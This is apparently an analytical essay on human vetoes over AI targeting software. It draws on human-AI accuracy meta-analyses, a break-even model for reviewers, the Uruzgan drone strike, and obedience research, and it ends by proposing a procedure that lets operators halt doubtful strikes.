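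On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone (effect size 0.64) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23). For a veto, it matters which of the two was better to begin with. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54).

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using software agents to search for papers and extract data. Their October 2026 release covers 420 papers, nearly all new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the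 AI by itself. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the three researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

In the 2024 figures for Maven, human analysts were much better than the software at recognising objects, which suggests that human review should help. If the software has since overtaken them, asking analysts to repeat its work might make targeting less accurate. A reviewer could still be better at a different part of the job, such as finding out whether a building's use has changed. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not show that dividing the work caused the better results.

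These averages are also an imperfect guide to vetoes because in many experiments a person can correct the machine in either direction, whereas a reviewer with a veto can only remove targets from the list. Refusing cannot cause an additional wrongful strike, but it can lose a valid target. Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how a military weighs wrongful strikes against lost valid targets, which an average accuracy score leaves out.

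### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Without review, the military strikes all 1,000, and 10% of the strikes hit the wrong target. The military could instead give a veto to one of two reviewers. Reviewer A would refuse 70% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the right ones, while Reviewer B would refuse 20% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

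| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations refused | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| Valid targets lost | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Strikes that go ahead | 1,000 | 885 | 890 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 3.4% | 9.0% |

Both reviewers lower the share of wrongful strikes, but B gives up 90 valid targets to prevent 20 mistakes. To decide whether a veto is worth having, let *W* be the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of missing a valid target. Without review, the mistakes cost 100*W*. With Reviewer A, they cost 30*W* + 45*M*. The veto pays when the second sum is smaller, which means when 70*W* is greater than 45*M*. In general:

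*break-even value of W ÷ M = valid targets lost ÷ wrongful strikes prevented*

A's veto is worth having even if a wrongful strike is somewhat less bad than a missed target, as long as it is more than 0.64 times as bad (45 ÷ 70). B's veto is worth having only if a wrongful strike is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed target (90 ÷ 20).

Reviewer A refuses 115 nominations and reviewer B refuses 110, so a commander who looked only at the number of refusals would struggle to tell them apart. But A is right in 61% of refusals and B in 18%. Although most of B's refusals are wrong, B's veto can still do more good than harm if the military regards bombing a family as at least five times as bad as letting a supply lorry go.

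The cadets would fall between A and B. After the rough correction above, their final answers contradicted the AI in about 69% of the easier trials when it was wrong and 12% when it was right. At those rates, with 100 wrong nominations in 1,000, the break-even would be about 1.5. But half the advice in that experiment was wrong, so the cadets had far more mistakes to find than a reviewer of good software would.

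The share of wrong nominations changes the answer a great deal, even if the reviewers stay exactly as good as they were.

| Nominations that are wrong | Break-even for A | Break-even for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.11 | 0.75 |

As software improves, a veto catches fewer mistakes, and most of the targets it blocks are valid. Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with the better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A military that cuts its software's error rate from 10% to 1% should therefore not assume that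 its old review process still works.

This calculation is for designing a procedure. An operator may not use it to trade one civilian against a number of missed targets, because the law forbids attacking someone known to be a civilian whatever the ratio. It also treats all mistakes of one kind as equal, so a wrongly labelled empty shed and a wrongly labelled school each count as one wrongful strike, though nobody would give them the same *W*. Reviewers who concentrate on the targets where a mistake would kill the most people can do better than the averages suggest.

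### Missiles and buildings

Missing a target does the most harm in air defence. A battery that wrongly holds fire on an incoming missile may lose its own crew and the people it was defending, and it can't try again. If the opposite mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard, *W* could well be smaller than *M*. If missing the missile is five times as bad, *W* ÷ *M* is 0.2, and neither A nor B should have a veto at a 10% error rate.

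Time pressure makes this worse, because someone who performs like Reviewer A with ten minutes and a second source may perform like Reviewer B with 55 seconds on a Patriot countdown. A veto that takes ten seconds to use also delays the launch against every real attacker the crew stops to check.

Vetoes may still be justified in air defence, depending on the situation. Near a busy airport in a tense but mostly peaceful region, a large share of the tracks labelled hostile might be civilian, and each mistake could kill hundreds of people, so there is a strong case for a veto. The same two factors count against a veto during a missile barrage in airspace closed to civilian traffic, when few of those tracks are likely to be civilian and a mistake would probably kill fewer people. Keeping the veto either on or off for a whole war is therefore unlikely to suit both situations.

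In a planned strike, a target that a reviewer wrongly refused is often still there the next day. Suppose the military can then check and strike 80% of the valid targets that Reviewer A refused, with no other drawback. A then loses nine valid targets instead of 45, and the break-even falls from 0.64 to 0.13. B's falls from 4.5 to 0.9. A veto that only delays a strike therefore loses far fewer valid targets than one that removes a target for good, so even a poor reviewer may be worth having.

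Some planned targets are urgent because a commander may leave the house, or a launcher may fire at a town, before anybody finishes checking. For these targets, *M* includes the people whom the commander or the launcher goes on to kill, and the calculation is more like the one for air defence.

Missing an ordinary target costs less still when the software produces more nominations than the military can attack. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, against 50 a day for an AI system. Suppose the military has the aircraft and munitions for only 800 of the 1,000 nominations, and that wrong ones are spread evenly through the list:

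| 800 strikes chosen from | Wrong targets hit | Valid targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 80 | 720 |
| Nominations that A has reviewed | 27 | 773 |
| Nominations that B has reviewed | 72 | 728 |

When there are more targets than bombs and the valid targets are about equally valuable, vetoes can improve accuracy without reducing military effectiveness. Each refusal frees a bomb for another target on the list, so the military hits more valid targets with a review than without one, even when Reviewer B does the review. The argument that vetoes reduce military effectiveness is strongest when targets are scarce, but the makers of targeting software promise plenty of targets.

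Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that armed forces used to show restraint partly because they couldn't find every lawful target, and that software removes this limit. A veto used only to reject misidentified targets would not restore that limit. A force could make almost no errors and still lawfully cause far more destruction than before.

### When the reviewer has the same picture

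The calculation assumes that a reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes has a reasonable chance of catching each one. This assumption fails if the reviewer and the software use the same information. Both may misidentify a lorry photographed from an angle that makes it look like a launcher. An out-of-date entry in a shared database will probably mislead both too, as could have happened at Minab.

Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from faults in the shared information, and Reviewer A cannot detect any of them. A still catches 70% of the other 40, which is 28. If A also loses 45 valid targets as before, the break-even rises from 0.64 to 1.6, even though A's skill and attention have not changed.

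Adding a second reviewer does little to fix this. Suppose two people, each as good as A, can each refuse a target. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91 of the 100 wrong nominations, 21 more than A alone. They also refuse about 88 valid targets, 43 more than A alone. The second person is worth adding if a wrongful strike is at least about twice as bad as a missed target. But if both people look at the faulty shared information, the second catches only eight more mistakes while still refusing 43 more valid targets, so a wrongful strike would have to be about five times as bad as a missed target to justify adding them. A commander who sees two signatures could easily assume the checks were independent.

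Human review catches more errors when the reviewer checks a different source of intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends that analysts confirm a model's identification through another kind of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the model rates the identification as almost certain, and preferably even then. This works only if the software has not already used that source. When a system combines drone video, phone data and informants' reports into one score, an analyst who looks up the phone data may be counting the same evidence twice. Reviewers therefore need to know which sources went into the score so that they can check a different one.

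## Why do operators with doubts go along with a strike?

A reviewer who compares a target's label with a second source may find that the two conflict, and so notice an error that many participants in the automation-bias experiments missed. Noticing it helps only if the reviewer tells someone, often a superior who wants to hear that the target is good, and keeps saying it if the superior disagrees. Several people had doubts about a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, but it still went ahead.

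### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

People, not software, labelled this target from drone video, and unusually full records of what they said are public. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation fills about 2,000 pages, which the ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database* lists in 28 parts. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) includes the military's transcript of the crews' conversations.

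Before dawn, an American Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A few kilometres to the north, a gunship crew saw vehicles driving towards the village. The passengers were all civilians. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, they included men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university and parents taking children to see relatives.

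The team's air controller, who directed aircraft for the captain in command, thought the vehicles were hostile from the start. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) quotes him calling them "bad" and saying "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage." He needed evidence of a threat, mainly weapons. A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the search. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat channel. The drone crew read these messages and chose what to radio to the controller. The screeners had no direct line to him or the captain.

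At 05:36 the screeners reported a child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew's camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not a rifle. He passed the report on as "two possible children." He later told McHale that he called something "possible" when the crew were unsure of a screener's call. This account comes from Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the investigation file, published on Geographical Imaginations.

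Two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the crew said they were in their early teens. The screeners then agreed to call them "adolescents," and later reduced their count to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The chief screener and the controller meant different things by "adolescent." *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that the screener used it for children she thought were between seven and 13. The controller told McHale that to him it meant a young adult of 15. If the screener in Florida called an eight-year-old an adolescent, the controller in Afghanistan could therefore think the child was old enough to fight.

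| Time | Who told whom | What they reported about children |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners to drone crew | One child, then two |
| 05:38 | Drone pilot to controller | Two possible children |
| 07:38 | Drone pilot to controller | Two possible children, then "early teens" |
| Soon afterwards | Drone pilot to controller | One adolescent |
| Before the strike | Briefing for helicopter crews | Nothing |

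The last row comes from an account reprinted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). According to that account, the helicopter crews heard only that there were 21 "military-aged males" and at least three weapons.

The drone crew never passed a second doubt to the controller. Shortly before seven, after two jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The chief screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. The crew's intelligence coordinator answered that they might be flanking, or circling round to attack from the side. The screener wrote back that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking," meaning the American and Afghan troops.

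Others raised objections at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, arrived shortly after eight and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised the commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. Petit had just taken a call from his own superior, Colonel Gus Benton, who had walked into another operations centre asking, "Have we dropped?" Petit understood that Benton wanted a strike, but he accepted a more cautious plan in which helicopters would stop the vehicles so troops could search them.

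Nobody told the captain on the ground, who had the authority to order a strike himself. At 08:46, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles on his order. He later insisted that he had warned Kandahar before the strike, and an officer there insisted that headquarters would have stopped him if he had warned them. The investigators could not find the messages that would have settled the dispute.

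Village elders identified 23 dead, and military investigators counted 15 or 16. Nobody found any weapons. McHale concluded that the drone crew had ignored or played down evidence that the vehicles were not an attacking force. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, a military spokesman, said of the crew, "They did not report the ambiguity of what they were seeing."

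The people with doubts spoke up. The screeners wrote down their doubts within minutes, and Cowan persuaded his commander. But the screeners could reach the captain only through a crew that disagreed with them, and Cowan's advice had not reached the captain when he acted. The chief screener also had reasons to stop after two messages. She thought the passengers could have been hostile, did not know that a strike was coming, and told McHale that it was not her job to second-guess commanders.

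Holder argues that the drone crew were trying to meet the requirements for a lawful strike, so they treated a report of children as an obstacle. He does not think they knowingly passed children off as fighters. No one in the transcript ever suggests that the passengers might not be Taliban. Holder warns that a single case cannot show how common this is, and adds that the investigators treated much of the crew's behaviour as normal.

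### Obeying an authority

Explanations of why people continue with something they object to usually start with Stanley Milgram's experiments. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), an experimenter ordered 40 men, one at a time, to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six men went on to the last of the 30 switches, and 14 refused earlier. Many of those who obeyed argued, sweated or trembled, so their obedience did not mean they had no doubts.

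In later versions of Milgram's experiment, only 40% of participants went to the end when they sat in the same room as the learner, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*. When participants did not have to give the shock themselves, 92.5% went along to the end. An analyst who passes on a nomination for someone else to strike is in a similar position. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders. None of the 20 participants reached the last switch, and nearly all stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed. At Uruzgan, the lawyer and the captain also disagreed, but neither the drone crew nor the helicopter crews heard the disagreement.

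Milgram also studied what happened when other people refused. The participant worked alongside two more "teachers," both actors. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants then continued to the end.

Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's work in a study published in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. At that point 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in one of Milgram's versions. Adding a single actor who refused early made little difference, as 19 of 30 participants (63%) were still ready to continue. A refusal by one colleague may therefore help much less than refusals by two, although the actor in Burger's study left before the learner had strongly objected.

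Critics have questioned whether Milgram measured obedience. *The Obedience Experiments* describes an early wave of criticism, largely about ethics and method, and a second that began in the 2000s. Some critics doubt that participants believed the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, about 80% said they had fully or probably believed this, but Gina Perry and her colleagues later found in his records that the participants who believed it were more likely to refuse.

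Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goal. They point out that the prompt most like an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on," worked worst, and that nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing it. Their explanation fits the Uruzgan drone crew better than blind obedience does. The crew wanted to protect the troops, and nobody ordered them to doubt the screeners. The pilot told McHale that calling the movement flanking was the "conservative" choice because it kept the troops safe.

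Milgram's participants were civilians who could leave without penalty. An operator who refuses may be charged with disobedience under military law, so Milgram's obedience rates don't reflect one of the main reasons to obey.

### Agreeing with the rest of the crew

People also go along with colleagues who have no power over them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, each participant compared the lengths of lines in a group where everyone else was an actor. In some rounds, the actors all gave the same plainly wrong answer. Participants agreed with them about 37% of the time in those rounds, although people answering alone were almost always right. About a quarter of participants never gave in.

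When one other person in the room gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. An ally who gave a different wrong answer from the majority's also helped, so part of the benefit came from breaking the agreement. But if the ally joined the majority halfway through, most of the errors came back.

Something similar seems to have happened in the drone crew. At 07:19 the intelligence coordinator suggested over the intercom that the people in the vehicles might have called off their attack. He did not mention that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving. The pilot replied, "They are turning south, huh?" The coordinator agreed at once and pointed to a road. The pilot then radioed the controller that the vehicles' road was trending south.

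Asch's lines were easy to judge, so participants who conformed usually had good evidence that the group was wrong. An operator watching blurred infrared video may be reasonable to agree with an experienced colleague, but agreement can also reinforce a mistake. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the official review recommended measures against confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for an existing belief (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, 2021).

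### Whose act does it feel like?

Emilie Caspar and other researchers have tested whether orders change how strongly people feel an action is their own. A volunteer presses a key that may give another person a painful shock, hears a tone shortly afterwards and estimates the delay between the key press and the tone. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they feel they caused the result, so researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

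Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found that people had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Volunteers who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves, so responsibility did not simply pass to them from the person obeying. If this carries over to a strike, the operator and the commander may each feel that somebody else did it.

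*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that orders weakened civilians' sense of agency but made no reliable difference to junior officer cadets, whose sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Personality did not explain the gap, and the researchers suspect the military environment did. Privates also had a low sense of agency, but a second group of cadets, with several years of officer training, did not. Training people to take command may therefore restore some of their sense of agency.

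Refusing may not restore the sense of agency either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone. The researchers suggest that disobedience is a more complex decision for cadets and that they do not fully see it as their own.

These experiments offer only indirect evidence about operators. Psychologists disagree about how well the time estimates measure responsibility, and someone with a low score is not necessarily more likely to obey.

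### When the machine is the authority

People have obeyed robots in experiments, though usually less readily than they obey humans. In 2013 Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, a deliberately dull task, for up to 80 minutes. When participants tried to stop, the person or small robot in charge told them to continue. Twelve of 14 people obeyed the human to the end, and six of 13 obeyed the robot. The study was very small, and no lives were at stake.

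People may defer more to a machine in an emergency. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an exit it indicated, although half had just watched it navigate badly. An operator under attack has at least as strong a reason to accept whatever guidance is available.

Targeting software normally only recommends, but *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that layers of information and decision software can still "nudge or coerce" operators into complying with an algorithm's assessment. For instance, a refused recommendation can stay on the screen until someone explains the refusal. Kahn and colleagues add that the need for speed could lead officers to hand decisions to software even when they know it introduces errors.

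*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue, 2025) is the closest test with military participants. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with one that favoured restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

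The cadets also said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. But their time estimates showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. Operators may therefore still feel that they are acting, while believing that they share the responsibility with the machine. The study also suggests that an AI that recommended caution could make it easier to hold fire.

### Blame for overriding the machine

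An operator deciding whether to speak up may also think about the inquiry afterwards. If people judge operators more harshly for wrongly overriding the machine than for wrongly following it, following it is safer for the operator's career, even when both mistakes do the same harm.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Jurors judged the same mistake more harshly when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. In that case, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when jurors heard nothing about AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed.

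An earlier experiment found a limit to this. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice about a treatment that then harmed the patient. Participants judged doctors most favorably when they followed advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect doctors in the same way, but accepting it did not make participants judge them much more harshly either. People seem to consider what is normal in the profession as well as what the machine recommended. If most reviewers approve nominations, an operator who refuses one departs from both normal practice and the machine's recommendation.

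In contrast, other research suggests that people often blame someone more for doing harm than for failing to prevent it, so an operator who holds fire should be blamed less. But this difference may disappear in a unit whose members see holding fire as abandoning their own troops.

*Following wrong suggestions* (2019) found that people tended to blame themselves less after following a wrong suggestion from a computer than from a person, although responses to the computer varied more. The study was about everyday suggestions, but if operators react similarly, going along with software would be easier to live with than going along with a colleague.

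None of these blame studies used a military setting, and military inquiries do lead to punishment for strikes that went ahead. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports that General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. A reprimand usually means that an officer's career is effectively over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). An officer who knew this would have good reason to speak up about a doubtful strike. But refusing displeases a superior immediately, while officers are punished for a mistaken strike only if the mistake is discovered.

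### What the organisation rewards

A unit can discourage doubts without ordering anyone to keep quiet. In April 2011 Taliban fighters attacked an American patrol in Sangin, in southern Afghanistan. The crew of a Predator saw three people firing from a field and took them for Taliban. An analyst in Indiana noticed that they were shooting away from the Marines on the road. He first identified them as friendly, then wrote that he could not tell who they were, but he remained sure about the direction of fire.

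The analyst's messages went to an intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California. They thought he had the direction wrong and asked him to check, but they did not tell the drone crew, so the pilot did not know about the analyst's doubts. The analyst did not know that a strike was imminent. The missile killed two members of the patrol, Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic.

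The unit directing the strike had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. The investigating officer thought the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. They answered that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. This rule was meant to protect troops under fire, but it discouraged a comment that could have saved the two killed in the strike.

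Commanders have a real reason for such rules, since a delay can also kill people. The Marines at the base were trying to help a patrol that had been under fire for nearly half an hour. At Uruzgan, the helicopter crews knew the Special Forces team well, and one pilot told McHale that he believed the team was "about to get rolled." Someone who asks for another minute in that situation may seem to be risking friends' lives.

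Quotas also push operators to go along with strikes. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombia's army rewarded units for killing guerrillas, with benefits such as leave and promotion. Soldiers murdered civilians and presented them as rebels killed in combat. Colombia's special peace tribunal has counted at least 6,402 victims. Those soldiers knew whom they were killing, unlike an operator who honestly doubts a label, but this is the clearest documented case of what can happen when an army promotes people for the number of enemies they report killing. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender recalled a milder form of this pressure, with superiors shouting for more targets.

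Contractors also have an employer to think about. The chief screener at Uruzgan worked for SAIC, which had a $49 million contract to help the Air Force analyse drone video and other intelligence. The Army's special operations command suggested that a civilian might avoid a definite call for fear of liability or trouble over the contract. McHale accepted that contractors have separate interests, but he found nothing the screeners did or failed to do that had harmed the decision.

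A commander can also remove an objector without a trial. In January 2003, after suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, Israel planned to bomb a Fatah building in Gaza while people were inside. A lieutenant in Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, was supposed to report when the building was occupied. He withheld the information because he believed the aim was to kill whoever was inside, and the attack did not take place (Ronen Bergman, *Rise and Kill First*, 2018). The army removed him from his post but did not court-martial him. Later that year, 27 serving and former Israeli pilots announced that they would refuse to attack Palestinian population centres, and the air force grounded those who still flew.

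### People who stopped

The lieutenant in Unit 8200 could stop the attack because the people planning it needed his report. An analyst whose software sends a nomination straight to several commanders cannot stop a strike this way. The Uruzgan screeners had even less power, since they could only add information to a decision that others could make without them.

After their first shots, the Kiowa crew at Uruzgan also stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, but it was too late for most of the victims. They had a clearer view than the drone crew and did not have to persuade anyone before acting on what they saw.

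When a person first objects also seems to matter. Andre Modigliani and François Rochat studied recordings from one of Milgram's later experiments and found that participants who began to object early were more likely to refuse eventually. They could not show that objecting early caused the refusal, because firmer people may be more likely to do both. Still, the finding fits how hard it is to object after hours of going along, when refusing also implies that staying silent earlier was a mistake.

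Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson intervened in a much more dangerous situation. On 16 March 1968, he was flying a scout helicopter over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American soldiers were massacring its inhabitants. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the group. He then persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly the villagers out. His report to his superiors helped lead to an order to stop the killing.

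Thompson had several advantages over most people who have doubts. From the air he could see bodies and no enemy fire. He commanded his own aircraft, belonged to a different unit from the soldiers on the ground, and had two crewmen, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, who backed him.

Thompson was not formally punished, but he still faced reprisals. After he testified about the massacre, he received death threats, and people left dead animals on his porch. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said publicly that Thompson was the one who deserved punishment. In 1998, 30 years after the massacre, the Army awarded the Soldier's Medal to all three crew members, including Andreotta, who had died in the war.

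## What would a right to refuse need in order to work?

Most operators who doubt a target lack Hugh Thompson's advantages, so they need a procedure for stopping an attack. Check firing, abort calls and red cards are procedures that already exist for certain jobs, but armed forces developed them before software could send the same target nomination to several units at once.

### A procedure for stopping a strike

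The operator would first look at the image and record what is in it, perhaps "bus, several small people beside it". The software would show its classification only after the operator had recorded this.

Some operators will still follow bad advice even if they record their own observation first. In the West Point experiment, participants also answered before they heard the AI's advice, and some switched to a wrong answer. The record is useful because it preserves the disagreement even when the operator gives in. If the observation and the label conflict, the software can pause the nomination automatically, and the operator has evidence for any later inquiry.

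An operator who sees only nominated objects will still guess that the software has flagged whatever is on the screen. Mixing in images of things nobody has nominated would weaken that clue, but would add some review time.

Anyone in a named role could call a hold without first giving a reason. These roles might include the sensor operator, image analysts, pilot and legal adviser. Their call would go straight to the officer with target engagement authority. At Uruzgan, the analysts who reported children could reach that officer only through a drone crew that disagreed with them. People often notice that something looks wrong before they can explain it, and requiring a reason first rewards those who overstate their certainty. The caller should still explain as soon as there is time, so that whoever checks the target knows what to look for.

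A refusal would place a hold on the target that binds every unit able to strike it. Otherwise the target nomination may pass to a more willing operator, as seems to have happened between allies at Hawija. The hold has to follow the building or vehicle itself, because a hold on a track number would fail if the system gave the same object a new number, as happened with the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down.

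A second officer with the authority to approve the strike would resolve the hold within a set time. This officer should have had no part in preparing the strike and should consult a source that the software did not use. If time runs out, a planned strike would not go ahead. If the officer decides that the target is valid, they would approve the strike under their own name and someone else would carry it out, so that the person who doubted the target never has to choose between firing and disobeying.

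The Pentagon already handles some other approvals in a similar way. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on getting counter-drone equipment to troops faster. Under the memo, each approval hurdle gets a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalating disputes, but anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation. In targeting, requiring an explanation for each refusal would make refusing more work than approving, so the person who overrules a hold should write the explanation instead.

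The right would protect operators who refuse in good faith, meaning that they honestly doubted the target and did not hide what they saw, even if the doubt turned out to be wrong. It has to protect them from reprimands, poor evaluations and transfers as well as courts-martial. Unit procedures should state in writing that calling a hold is part of the job, so that a prosecutor cannot treat it as disobedience.

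Finally, the unit would log every hold, every rejection of the machine's label and every decision to overrule someone who raised doubts, and people outside the chain of command would review the log. The log should also include approvals, with the time spent on each and the software version, so that a commander can see who approves everything as well as who causes delays.

### The European rule for civilian AI

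Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people who oversee high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, something like the first half of this right. Developers must design these systems so that the overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

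The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even if it did, Article 14 would give a targeting operator only the power and permission to override the system. It would not protect an operator whose override turned out to be wrong, or prevent a colleague from acting on the rejected output. The rule most worth copying is that two people must separately confirm a result, provided that they don't both rely on the same faulty information.

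### Ninety seconds at 02:47

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a situation the procedure would have to handle. At 02:47 a commander receives a recommendation, with a confidence score of 0.94, to strike one of seven targets on a list. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to approve the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer to give advice.

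The commander has no standard procedure, so they invent one. They ask the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, and ask the ally's intelligence staff an improvised question. They then approve the strike, which goes as planned. The author, who writes as "someone who has been in the room," thinks the commander was lucky to invent the right process.

Under the procedure above, the 90 seconds might run like this:

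| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Before the shift | The allies agree whose standard applies, and Australian analysts check the seven targets |
| 0–15 seconds | An Australian analyst records what the video shows, with the label hidden |
| 15–25 seconds | The software shows its label, the 0.94 and the sources behind it |
| 25–55 seconds | The legal officer advises |
| 55–90 seconds | The commander approves or declines |
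| After 90 seconds | Without approval, there is no strike |

Anyone in a named role can call a hold at any point. Suppose the analyst records "two adults, one child, getting into a car" and the software then reports a lone fighter. The conflict triggers a hold after 15 seconds. A second authority is unlikely to resolve it in the remaining 75 seconds, so the opportunity to strike probably passes. The target goes back on the list with the analyst's observation attached for the next shift to check.

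Whether this is acceptable depends on why the window is closing, which the scenario doesn't specify. If the man is about to drive away, the military loses an opportunity. If he is about to fire a rocket, people may die because of the hold, so the officer with authority should be able to end it early and be held accountable for that decision.

The commander was short of time mostly because of how the allies divided the work. The ally's staff had 16 hours, while the commander had 90 seconds. An Australian analyst could have worked beside the staff and raised doubts without delaying anything. The question of whose standard applies could also have been settled before 02:47. According to the author, the United States, Britain and NATO each use a different phrase for the human role, Australia has not published a choice between them, and in practice its commanders work to whatever standard the ally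 has built into the tool.

An Australian hold also cannot stop the ally, which may strike the target itself. The two countries could agree in advance that the ally's approving officer must read the doubt and record an answer before any strike. Without such an agreement, the hold would keep Australia out of the strike but might not protect the people in the car.

### The five Australian proposals

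The author of the article on The Cove offers five procedures for units to try before formal doctrine catches up.

In the first, a call-and-response, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item aloud. This would tell the commander which model produced the recommendation and whether anyone distrusts its data. But the exchange begins with the recommendation and includes no human observation. It would work better if the operator first read out their own observation.

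A "bias flag" would mark a recommendation when the model's training data is of unknown origin or comes from a partner, or when the model was recently updated. The flag only changes the paperwork and triggers a later review; it "does not stop the strike." In a coalition where an ally supplies the software, nearly every recommendation would be flagged, and commanders would soon stop noticing. A flag would be more useful if it required a second source before approval.

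The author also proposes that a second officer review strikes above some threshold, such as a certain level of expected civilian harm. This is the strongest of the five proposals, because the second officer can withhold approval and the unit has to specify the maximum delay in advance. However, the threshold may miss the worst mistakes. If the software labels a school as a barracks, whatever caused that error may also make the estimate of civilian harm too low to trigger a review. Reviewing a random sample of strikes with low estimated harm would help catch these mistakes.

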